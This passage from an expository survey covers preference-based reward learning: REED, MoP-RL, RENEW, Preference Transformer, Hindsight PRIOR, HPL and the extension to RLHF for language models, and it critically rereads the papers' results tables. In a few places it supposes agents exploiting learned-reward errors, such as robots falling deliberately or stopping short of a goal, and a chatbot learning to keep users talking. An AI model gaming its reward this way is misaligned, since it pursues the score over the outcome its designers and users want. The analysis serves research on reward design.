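The guarantee also requires the influence of the environment's past states to fade quickly enough that errors in the state estimates do not build up. This depends partly on how much the possible next states overlap when the agent takes the same action in two different states. A grid where the agent moves one cell at a time does not meet the condition, because two distant cells have no next cell in common.

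## Does it help to train the reward network to predict transitions?

Zolnouri and Cayci use a dynamics model to work out which state the agent is in, whereas Metcalf and colleagues use transition data to help a reward network generalise from few labels. Their method, REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), trains part of the network to predict where each action leads, so that a label about opening a door with a gripper can also affect the score for opening it with an elbow.

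### How REED works

A standard reward network takes the state and the action together as one list of numbers. REED splits the network and trains it in five steps:

1. One small network turns the state into an *encoding*, a list of numbers that represents it. Another encodes the action.
2. A third network combines the two into an encoding of the state-action pair.
3. A linear layer uses this combined encoding to predict the encoding of the next state.
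4. Training compares the prediction with the encoding of the state that actually followed, and adjusts the networks to improve the match.
5. A second linear layer turns the combined encoding into a reward score. The usual preference loss trains this layer and makes further adjustments to the encoders.

The layer in step 3 is deliberately simple, because a more powerful one could do most of the predicting itself. The combined encoding would then not need to contain much about the outcome.

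The first four steps need no labels, so they can use every transition the agent has stored. In a simulated robot walking task, the agent ran for 500,000 time steps, far more than the labelled segments covered. REED repeats the prediction training before each new batch of questions to the teacher.

### Two losses, one of which can collapse

Metcalf and colleagues tried two ways of measuring the match in step 4. Write $\hat y$ for the predicted encoding and $y$ for the actual one, after some further processing. The *distillation* loss is

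$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = -\cos(\hat y, y),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training treats $y$ as fixed and moves only the prediction towards it.

This loss has a useless solution, which researchers call *representation collapse*. If the network gives every state the same encoding and ignores the action, its prediction is always right and the loss reaches its minimum of −1. But the encoding contains no information, so a reward layer that takes it as input gives every step the same score.

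The *contrastive* loss makes the network pick out the true next state from a set of candidates. In simplified form, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\hat y,\, y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\hat y,\, y_k)/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates $y_k$, including the true one. A network that encodes every state alike can only guess. With ten candidates, its loss is log 10, or 2.30, so training pushes it to tell states apart.

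The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in cosine similarity affect the loss. Metcalf and colleagues used 0.005. Suppose the true next state has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the prediction and the nine others have 0.94. Dividing the gap of 0.01 by 0.005 gives 2, so the network assigns the true state a probability of 0.45, and the loss falls to 0.80.

Distillation often collapsed on tasks where a robot arm manipulated objects. Observations in those tasks change slowly, and the average cosine similarity between the agent's stored observations was 0.9. When the network received images instead of positions and joint angles, the average was 0.7 and distillation did not collapse. The problem also arises outside reward learning. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) warns that predicting encodings can lead to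 collapse, and adds a loss term to keep them diverse.

### Results with simulated teachers

Metcalf and colleagues added REED to PEBBLE, a 2021 preference-learning method in which the agent explores widely before the first preference questions and rescores its stored steps whenever the reward network changes. They tested it on three locomotion tasks and two manipulation tasks. At each point in training, they divided the agent's true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, then averaged these ratios. An average of 1 means the agent did as well as the one trained on the true reward. Because the average covers all of training, it depends on how quickly the agent learns as well as how well it finishes. The table shows averages over 10 runs, with labels from a simulated teacher that makes no mistakes.

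| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With distillation | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah, running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | Collapsed | 0.65 |
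| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | Collapsed | 0.47 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 |
| Mean | | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The distillation mean of 0.47 only makes sense if the collapsed runs count as zero. On the six locomotion rows alone, distillation averages 0.80 and PEBBLE 0.52.

The paper's abstract reports that REED recovered 83% of the performance of the true reward on the quadruped task with 50 labels, but neither REED column in this table contains that number. The original table lists 0.83 in the same row under Meta-Reward-Net, a competing method. A more detailed table in the paper's appendix gives 0.83 for contrastive REED, as does an earlier version of the work, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald,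 2022). The abstract is therefore probably right, and the 0.31 in the main table is probably an error. Replacing it with 0.83 raises the contrastive mean from 0.64 to 0.69.

Other quadruped entries also look misplaced. At 500 labels, the results printed for three competing methods match the earlier version's results for a different baseline, with and without REED. Comparisons between REED and those methods on this task are therefore unreliable.

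According to the abstract, REED also performs as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. By the averaged measure in the table, this is true for the quadruped. REED comes close on the walker (0.66 against 0.74) and falls further short on the cheetah (0.70 against 0.86).

The gains also depended on the teacher and the learning algorithm. When the simulated teacher answered 10% of the questions wrong, REED raised the quadruped's result with 50 labels from 0.40 to only 0.49 at best. Adding REED to PrefPPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method, helped the quadruped but lowered the walker's result at 200 labels from 0.93 to 0.78 with distillation and to 0.81 with the contrastive loss. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the weaker results with PrefPPO to slow learning, which leaves the agent with many similar transitions to train on.

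### Is it the transitions that help?

REED trains the network on much more data than the labels cover, which could help even if the network learned nothing about the dynamics. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with another task on the same stored images. They cropped and altered each image slightly, then trained the network to encode the original and the altered version alike. This task involves no actions or next states. The table averages the results over five amounts of feedback, from 50 to 1,000 labels.

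| Task, learned from images | PEBBLE | With altered images | With distillation | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Quadruped | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The altered images produced about a third of distillation's gain on the walker, three fifths on the quadruped and most of it on the cheetah. Predicting transitions produced a further gain, on average, in every task. The difference was clearest on the walker with 50 labels, where the score was 0.06 with or without the altered images, while the two versions of REED reached 0.18 and 0.28. But the control gave the action encoder no extra training, so the further gain could come from learning where actions lead or from encoding actions better.

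A second control raises more doubt about the manipulation results. REED encodes the state and the action separately, which PEBBLE's network does not, so Metcalf and colleagues also ran PEBBLE with the split network and no prediction task. They conclude that the split makes no meaningful difference. That fits the walker result, which fell from 0.74 to 0.68 at 500 labels, but not the manipulation results. With 2,500 labels, the split network alone scored 0.58 at pressing the button, against 0.49 for contrastive REED, and 0.33 at sweeping, against 0.21. REED's advantage on those tasks may therefore come from the split network, so the main evidence that predicting transitions helps is from locomotion.

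### A better estimate of the same sum

REED gives the network more information about each step but still sums the step scores as usual. The main simulated teacher also compares sums of true rewards, so REED's gains must come from estimating the step rewards better with few labels, not from modeling human judgment better. Another simulated teacher gives more weight to later steps, but it also counts only reward inside the segment.

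Like any additive model, REED can learn a reward for waiting at the door to the treasure if the judge counts expected future reward. REED might also spread this error, because it encodes actions with similar outcomes alike. Labels that favour waiting at the door could then raise the scores of other actions that lead to the door. Metcalf and colleagues did not test this kind of judge.

REED also relies on the sum of per-step rewards to divide credit among the steps of a segment, whereas a later method, Hindsight PRIOR, uses a dynamics model to guide that division.

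It is less clear how REED's scores would behave if the environment changed. If engineers repaired the rickety bridge, a frozen REED network would still encode crossing it based on where crossing led before the repair. If the encoders kept training on crossings of the repaired bridge, the encoding would move closer to those of other actions that reach the far bank, and the score might rise without new labels. But the reward layer need not rely on the part of the encoding that predicts the outcome.

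Metcalf and colleagues froze reward networks and trained new agents on them in the same tasks. In the same kind of test, agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues learned to exploit errors in the reward. On the quadruped, with more than 200 labels, new agents learned faster from REED's frozen reward than from the true one. On the walker, new agents usually did slightly worse than agents that had learned alongside the reward network. These results suggest that REED overfits less to the behaviour it was trained on, but the test did not involve new dynamics.

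### Supplying the missing history

REED does not help with the cleaning robot whose state leaves out the crumbs, because its reward model still gives the same total reward whether the robot wipes or sweeps first.

A dynamics model can help here if the reward network reads its running estimate of the hidden state. In Zolnouri and Cayci's framework, the learner keeps a *belief* $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything observed so far. The reward for an action is the average over those states:

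$$r_b(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a).$$

Suppose sweeping is worth 1 if there are crumbs on the floor and 0 if there are none. If the dynamics model implies a 90% chance of crumbs after wiping and a 20% chance before, sweeping scores 0.9 in the clip where it follows wiping and 0.2 in the clip where it comes first. The learner still adds up step scores, but the total now depends on the order of the two steps.

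A drawback is that errors in the dynamics model affect the reward. Each update of the belief adds a new error and carries over part of the old one. If at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the old error carries over on average, Zolnouri and Cayci's bound limits the expected total error to $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error from a single update. This limit is twice the single-update error if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and ten times if it is 0.9.

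### Showing people imagined behaviour

A dynamics model can also generate the clips that people compare. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) introduces MoP-RL, which first trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. To choose an action, MoP-RL samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the learned rewards along the way. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats. The agent carries out only the first action of the final plan before planning again.

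The discarded plans are useful to show a judge because they range from nearly random behaviour to the behaviour the method currently rates highest. MoP-RL selects the pairs that are expected to be most informative for the judge to compare. The agent never has to carry out these plans, so the judge can evaluate a dangerous action without the agent taking it.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, using a simulated labeller that skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards. In the table, "preparation" means the episodes in which MoP-RL collected data for its dynamics model or PEBBLE explored without labels.

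| Task | Method | Episodes of preparation | Episodes of reward learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from coordinates | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, from coordinates | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, from images | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, from images | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Scratching an itch | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | −46.1 average reward |
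| Scratching an itch | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | −26.9 average reward |

Once its dynamics model exists, MoP-RL needs far less interaction with the environment, as Liu and colleagues claim. But with preparation included, it used about three times as many episodes as PEBBLE in the first maze and ten times as many in the itch task. The extra episodes are worthwhile if many users with different preferences can share one dynamics model, as Liu and colleagues suggest. The image maze was the only task where MoP-RL did better with fewer episodes overall. Ten imperfect demonstrations raised its success rate there to 68.8%, because the method could imitate them inside the dynamics model with more and more random actions and rank the noisier attempts lower.

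MoP-RL sums per-step rewards in the usual way, except that with images the network also keeps a running memory of earlier frames. The method is therefore as vulnerable as PEBBLE to wrong assumptions about how people judge behaviour. If the environment changes, the designer can retrain the dynamics model alone, provided the reward scores do not reflect the old dynamics.

### A test with real users

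The image maze and the itch task used simulated labels, but *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method with people. The method, DROPJ, learns a simulator from recordings of a car-racing game. A reward hand-written for the real game does not apply to the states this simulator produces, so the researchers had little choice but to use human labels. A person drives inside the simulator for a few minutes, deliberately including mistakes such as veering onto the grass, and then compares clips cut from those drives.

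The person also says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, the method can record a label of 1 in that clip's favour. If both are safe and the person prefers one, the method can record 0.75. Under the logistic formula, the best fit to a label of 0.75 is a difference of log 3, or about 1.1, between the two clips' summed rewards. A label of 1 keeps pushing the sums further apart, so safety influences the learned reward more than a preference for speed does.

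DROPJ's reward network takes as input the simulator's encoding of the current image and its memory of what came before. The simulator uses that memory to predict the next image, so the reward can draw on both history and learned dynamics, although the method still sums the network's scores. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that letting a user generate the clips greatly reduced computing time, that preferences worked substantially better than other kinds of feedback, and that the safety answers could make driving safer. These findings concern which clips to show and what to ask, so they do not isolate the effect of giving the reward network access to the dynamics.

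*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) builds a reward model from learned dynamics but trains it on videos paired with instructions, so it provides little evidence about how well such a model would learn from comparisons.

### Using preferences to repair the dynamics model

A learned simulator can be wrong, and an agent that plans in it can exploit the errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the simulator lets the agent pass through a wall. In one clip the agent goes through the wall and reaches the goal in three steps, and in another it walks round in seven. A person asked which clip is better at the task may choose the first, which would teach the reward network to favour the impossible route, but will choose the second if asked which is more realistic.

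Their method uses the answers to the second question to train the dynamics model and leaves the reward alone. It keeps the usual logistic formula but replaces the sum of rewards with the log-probability of the segment under the learned dynamics $\hat T$:

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.4 to staying put. For a pair of one-step clips showing these outcomes, the formula gives a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4 that the person finds staying put more realistic. If the person chooses it, the loss is 0.92. Training that raises the probability of staying put to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.11.

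When learning dynamics from scratch this way, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million labels to match a model trained directly on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and collects labels mainly on states where several copies of the model make different predictions. In a five-by-five maze, 1,600 labels collected this way raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 83.8% to 96.5%, compared with 89.7% for the same number of labels on evenly chosen states. In a 20-by-20 maze, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 94.9% with RENEW and to 93.2% with even sampling. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the model, while even sampling made it worse.

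RENEW did less well on two control tasks with continuous states. When each question compared two candidate transitions, uniform sampling gave a lower error than RENEW on both tasks. The candidates in those tasks tend to be nearly identical, so comparing them gives little information, and disagreement between the copies is a less reliable sign of where the model is wrong.

A program that knew the true next state supplied all these labels, so how well people would do is untested. People can easily spot an agent walking through a wall, but probabilities are harder to judge. On a slippery floor where a move succeeds 80% of the time, both moving and staying put are realistic. A judge who always picks the more common outcome would train the model to treat slipping as nearly impossible. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim only at obvious violations of physics. They measured the accuracy and uncertainty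 of the repaired models, but not whether agents that planned with them behaved better.

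## Does it help to let the reward model read the whole segment?

Sometimes a step is good only because of something that happened earlier. In the Key task, an agent moves around a square room for 100 steps. It earns 1 for every step in a treasure zone, but only if it has already picked up a key in another zone. The state records only the agent's position, so the same step in the treasure zone can be worth 1 or 0.

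Early, Bewley and colleagues designed this task in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) to test reward models that read behaviour in order. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current step, and *non-Markov* if it also depends on earlier ones.

Suppose one clip shows the agent picking up the key and then spending ten steps in the treasure zone, and another shows the same events in the opposite order. Leaving aside the walk between the zones, the true totals are 10 and 0, but an additive model gives both clips the same sum. The model can learn that clips with a visit to the key zone tend to be better, but it can use this only by giving the key zone its own score, which the agent could then collect by standing there.

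### Tasks that no per-step reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task in a finite environment: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. Picture a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms and can play music or stay quiet in each. Its owner wants music in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the rewards for music in each room, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the rewards for quiet. Then

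$$(m_1 + q_2) + (q_1 + m_2) = (m_1 + m_2) + (q_1 + q_2).$$

The left side adds the values of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds the values of the two unacceptable ones. Since the totals are equal, the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than both unacceptable ones. For the same reason, an additive preference model cannot fit a judge who prefers both mixed clips to both uniform ones.

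When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, they nearly always found some sets that no Markov reward could express. They give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments with the same states and actions but different dynamics, yet have no single reward that works in both.

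The standard reply is that the designer can add memory to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to rewards that are Markov with respect to the original states. If the robot's state also records what it did in the last room, the owner can reward it for doing the opposite in the next. For the Key task, the state only needs to also record whether the agent has the key. The designer can also use several rewards at once, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that this can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

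Adding memory requires knowing what to remember, but Early and colleagues note that designers usually don't know this in advance. Recording everything is impractical because an agent with four possible moves has over a million possible ten-move histories. A learner therefore needs a compact summary of the past.

### Learning what to remember

Early and colleagues used a recurrent network called an LSTM, which reads the steps in order and updates a short list of numbers, $h$, after each one:

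$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat G = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).$$

Here $\delta$ is the learned rule for updating the memory and $\hat G$ is the predicted total. In the Key task, $h$ could be 0 before the agent picks up the key and 1 afterwards, and the score for a step in the treasure zone could equal $h$. Each score depends only on the current step and the ones before it.

The training data consisted of each trajectory's true total reward, supplied by a program, rather than comparisons between clips. Training reduced the squared error between the true and predicted totals. Totals are more informative than choices between clips, so these results do not show how well the method would learn from people's preferences.

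On the Key task, the additive model's squared error on totals averaged 7.76, against 0.39 for the version of the LSTM that did best across the five tasks. A network can still divide totals badly among the steps even when it predicts them well. Another version of the LSTM predicted the total directly from the final memory and calculated each step's reward from the change in its prediction. Its error on totals was slightly lower, at 0.36, but its error on single steps was 0.010, about ten times that of the best version and close to the additive model's 0.011.

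The agent needs the memory too. An agent that observes only its position cannot tell whether it should fetch the key or go to the treasure. Early and colleagues therefore gave the agent the state and $h$. Agents trained on the true reward without memory did poorly. In two of the five tasks, agents with the learned reward and memory did better than agents with the true reward and memory, perhaps because the learned versions were easier to learn from.

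The method assumes that the missing information affects the reward but not what happens next. In the Key task, the key changes the reward for the treasure and has no effect on how the agent moves. If the key also opened a door, the agent would face a partly hidden environment, which is a harder problem.

A reward model with memory can also learn the biases of the people whose ratings it is trained on. If they rate painful episodes, it could learn that a gentle ending improves the rating, as in the cold-water experiment. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should aim for gentle endings or for less pain overall.

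### Giving some steps more weight

Preference Transformer learns from comparisons and adds a second kind of dependence on the segment. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, predict choices with

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t - \sum_t w^2_t \hat r^2_t\Big).$$

The score $\hat r_t$ depends on the steps up to and including step $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. A transformer trained with the usual preference loss produces both.

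The weights in a segment add up to 1, so the model compares weighted averages and can represent judgements that no sum of fixed step scores fits well. For example, people rated the discomfort series 2, 5, 8, 4 as less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. If each score is minus the discomfort, the model can put all the weight on the 8 in the shorter series, which gives −8. In the longer series, it can split the weight equally between the 8 and the 4, which gives −6.

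Kim and colleagues don't use these weights when they train the agent. At each step, they feed the reward model the last 100 steps and use only the latest score as the reward. Suppose one step in a 100-step clip scores −2 and has a weight of 0.9, while the other 99 steps score 1 each and share the remaining 0.1. The weighted total is −1.7, so the model predicts a 15% chance that a judge would prefer this clip to one that scores 0 throughout. But the agent would receive −2 + 99 = 97 in total for the same behaviour. Dropping the weights can keep a judge's peak-end bias out of the agent's reward, but it can also discard the judge's view that one bad moment ruins a clip.

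Kim and colleagues tested the model on stored recordings of simulated robots. The researchers provided the human labels themselves by comparing 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips for each dataset. They also used labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher summed reward. The table gives average scores over four datasets of each kind.

| Task | Labels from | Additive | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
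|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | People | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Program | 26 | 39 | 50 | 59 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Hopping and walking | Program | 80 | 86 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |
| Robot arm | Program | 77 | 73 | 78 | 79 |

In the mazes, Preference Transformer's lead was nearly as large with the program's labels as with human ones. The program's labels fit the additive model's assumptions exactly, so most of that lead cannot come from modelling human judgement better. Kim and colleagues suggest that letting the reward model read the history gave the agent a better-shaped reward. But in the hopping and walking tasks, Preference Transformer had a clear lead only with human labels.

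Some of the disagreements between people and the program had little to do with history. In one pair of maze clips, the program preferred the robot that was closer to the goal even though it had flipped over, and the person preferred the other. A per-step score can penalise flipping over because the robot's current posture shows it.

The double backflip is a better test of whether history matters, because a robot's posture halfway through a flip does not show how many times it has already turned. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to turn over twice in each jump, but an agent trained with an additive reward model failed to learn it.

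Extra flexibility can also make results worse. With human labels, the LSTM scored below the additive model on six of the twelve datasets. A model that reads history has many more ways to fit the same few labels. For example, it could put a clip's whole score on the last step, once it has read the entire clip. When the agent later received a score at every step, the same event could be counted repeatedly.

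Giving the agent a memory did not help either. When Kim and colleagues added the previous step's predicted reward to the agent's input, the average maze score fell from 49 to 38. They suspect the score fell because the learning algorithm was designed and tuned for agents without memory. A single number is also a poor summary of what happened earlier, so the result is weak evidence about how a fuller memory would perform.

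### Sharing credit among the steps

Hindsight PRIOR reads the whole segment during training but still produces an ordinary per-step reward. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) address the problem that a preference label does not show which steps led to the choice. They assume that people pay most attention to the steps that best summarise a segment, and that these are the steps a dynamics model relies on to predict what happens next.

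Their dynamics model is a transformer that reads the segment and predicts the next state. In making the prediction, it gives each step an attention weight $\alpha_t$. The reward network's scores for the segment add up to $\hat G$, and an extra loss pushes each score towards its share of that total:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \big(\hat r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2.$$

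Suppose the network scores three steps 1 each, and their attention weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The total of 3 is split by these weights, so the targets are 0.6, 1.8 and 0.6, and the extra loss is 0.32. The preference loss still determines which clip should have the higher total. A network can bring the extra loss to 0 by scoring every step 0. When Verma and Metcalf made the extra loss large enough to overwhelm the preference loss, the agent learned nothing.

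Yu and colleagues describe the method as putting these attention weights into Preference Transformer's formula. In Verma and Metcalf's paper, however, the preference formula remains a plain sum, and the weights affect only training. The method therefore can't solve the Key task, because the trained network gives a step in the treasure zone the same score with or without the key.

Verma and Metcalf added their method to PEBBLE, the same base that REED uses, and tested it with a simulated teacher. On six robot-arm tasks, it raised the average success rate, measured relative to an agent trained on the true reward, from 0.56 to 0.66. On three locomotion tasks, it raised the average return, measured the same way, from 0.48 to 0.59. The teacher compared sums of true rewards, so the gains came from estimating those rewards better with few labels. In a window-opening task, the method did better with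 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

Two further tests help explain the gain. Using the extra loss to push all the scores in a clip towards their average gave about the same results as PEBBLE. Removing the credit sharing and instead training the reward network to encode the dynamics gave better results than PEBBLE, but not as good as the full method. This suggests that it matters which steps receive credit, beyond the benefit of knowing the dynamics.

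But attention weights show how much one layer of a network used a step to make its prediction, and this does not establish that the step caused a person's choice. A bounce off a wall may matter a great deal for predicting where a ball goes next but not at all to a person judging the game. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that what is important for the dynamics model's predictions may not matter to every judge, and they leave comparing the two to future work.

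Preference Transformer's weights are also hard to interpret because each one multiplies a score that already depends on earlier steps. Kim and colleagues found that the weights spiked at important moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over, but a high weight at one moment could reflect something that happened before it. To find out whether a step caused people's choice, researchers would have to change it and ask people to judge the clip again.

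### Scoring a step by what follows it

Hindsight Preference Learning, or HPL, looks forward. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let the score of a step depend on the steps that come after it in the clip, usually the next five. The method works in three stages:

1. A network learns from unlabelled recordings to compress the next few steps into a short code, and to predict which codes are likely after each state and action.
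2. A reward network scores each step given its state, its action and the code for what followed. The usual preference loss trains it on the sum of these scores.
3. For every step in the unlabelled recordings, the method samples 20 likely futures and averages the scores. The agent is trained on this average.

The last stage turns the result back into a reward on single state-action pairs, so the agent does not need a memory.

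Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a gamble that leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time. The safe action always leads to a neutral state and is the better choice, but the labelled clips contain too many wins. An additive network spreads the credit for a win over the whole clip, and in almost half of 500 runs it scored the gamble too highly. HPL consistently scored the safe action higher. For example, if HPL scores the gamble 3 when a win follows and −3 when a loss follows, the average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.4.

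Both methods predicted every label correctly, so the labels alone could not show which reward was better. Gao and colleagues note that an agent trained on the additive scores might still find the best policy. It would also learn that the gamble usually leads to a state with a low score.

Separating the outcome from its probability could help with the rickety bridge. After the repair, a designer could keep the scores for safe crossings and collapses, and estimate the new odds from new, unlabelled recordings. Gao and colleagues did not test changes in the dynamics, but they did test HPL with labelled clips from one group of agents and unlabelled recordings from another. HPL did better than the other methods in most of these tests.

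The predicted futures also depend on how the recorded agents behaved. If clumsy robots made most of the recordings, picking up a cup will usually be predicted to end in dropping it, so the action will get a low score even when a careful robot does it. An outcome can count more than once, because it affects the scores of several earlier steps as well as the step where it happens. If recorded agents usually waited briefly at a door before taking the treasure behind it, HPL could credit each step of waiting.

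HPL's largest gain was on a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen. Using human labels and recordings of 25 human demonstrations, it scored 71, compared with 14 for the additive model and 11 for Preference Transformer. Imitating the preferred clips scored 36. The results varied widely between runs, and on another set of pen recordings HPL scored 33, barely better than the 31 from imitation.

### How much of the improvement comes from the preference model?

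Gao and colleagues also reran the older methods on Kim and colleagues' human labels for hopping and walking. The table gives averages over the same four datasets.

| Method | Kim and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 62 | 78 |
| Preference Transformer | 84 | 81 |
| HPL | | 90 |
| True reward | 84 | 100 |

The gap between the additive model and Preference Transformer shrank from 21 points to 3. On one hopping dataset, the additive model's score rose from 12 to 64.

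One likely reason is that the two teams handled the overall level of the reward differently. In these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a network that gives mostly negative scores can teach the robot to fall to stop losing reward. Comparisons of equal-length clips do not rule out such scores. Gao and colleagues prevented negative scores in all three reward models for these tasks because they found that performance was otherwise much worse in some of them. Part of the apparent advantage of reading history may have come from this kind of detail.

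HPL's lead over the additive model in the rerun is more convincing because both used the same setup. But the additive model did better on one of the two walking datasets, which the averages don't show. The 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues gives the formulas for Preference Transformer and the regret model side by side but does not compare their performance.

### What happens after the clip ends

None of these models takes what happens after a labelled clip as input when scoring it. The LSTM and Preference Transformer score each step from what came before it. Hindsight PRIOR's dynamics model predicts the state after the clip, but passes only its attention weights to the reward network. HPL uses up to five future steps, but none beyond the end of the clip. If a clip ends just before a car hits a wall, all four methods have to attribute the judge's dislike of it to the steps before the crash.

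One possible advantage of reading history is that a network given the previous state can score the change in value, which rewards the agent for arriving at the door to the treasure but not for waiting there.

But training on the labels may not produce this solution. If a judge prefers a clip that begins with the agent already waiting at the door, the network has to assign the credit to the waiting, because the clip doesn't show the arrival.

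In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, Preference Transformer's score rose as the robot got closer to the goal, which they take as a sign that the score matched what people wanted. Rewarding closeness does little harm if the robot can stay at the goal and keep receiving the highest score. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, the robot could collect more reward by stopping just short of it.

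## Does the problem arise in training language models?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Within a single answer, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. These dynamics never change, so scores that reflect them cannot go out of date as the scores for the rickety bridge did. A token's score can also depend on all the earlier tokens, because the state includes them.

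In a conversation, the next state also includes the user's reply and, if the model uses tools, whatever a search engine or database returns. Suppose a user writes that a program keeps crashing. The model's tokens determine the text of its response, but whether the program works afterward depends on the user and their computer. Knox and colleagues warn that people often confuse conversing with a user with generating a single response. Choosing the tokens of a response is also a sequence of decisions, but the user takes no part until the response is finished.

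### A whole response as one step

Usually, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each whole response a single score. The language model receives this score at the last token. Knox and colleagues therefore treat each response as a single action and each comparison as a choice between two one-step segments.

Knox and colleagues point out that developers then train the model to give the highest-scoring response at each turn, as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This makes sense for summarising a text, where nothing needs to follow, but they note that developers did the same for systems that hold long conversations, including ChatGPT.

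Suppose the model can answer the user with the crashing program in two ways. It can guess at a fix, which earns a reward of 1 and no later reward. Or it can ask which version the user has, which earns 0 immediately but lets the model solve the problem in the next turn for a reward of 3. A judge who counts only immediate reward prefers the guess with probability 0.73, and a model trained on that reward with a discount factor of 0 will guess. A judge who goes by regret prefers the question with probability 0.88, because the guess has an advantage of 1 − 3 = −2 and the question has an advantage of 0. These advantages already account for the next turn, so the model can choose the response with the higher one.

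On the regret account, the learned score is an advantage, and ignoring later turns is defensible because the discount factor makes no difference when an advantage is used as the reward. A talk on this work, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, offers this as a hypothesis about why the standard method works so well. But the training procedure is the same on either account, so its success cannot show which one is right. Knox and colleagues compared the two accounts using people's judgments of a delivery van, not of chatbot responses. Defending the neglect of later turns in this way also requires judges to foresee how the rest of a conversation will go.

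The two accounts do lead to different procedures when people compare several turns at once. With a discount factor of 0, the partial return formula leaves out every response after the first, as noted in the talk, while the regret formula includes them all.

Adding up response scores over a conversation would cause another problem, because comparisons between responses do not determine the overall level of the scores. If every score were 2 too high, a model trained on their sum would gain an extra 2 for each turn and could learn to keep the user talking.

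A designer who wants the model to learn from the long-term results of its conversations needs a reward that can be added up across steps. Knox and colleagues suggest learning one with the regret model. They acknowledge that this requires repeatedly re-estimating advantages, which is difficult for language models.

### Scores for single tokens

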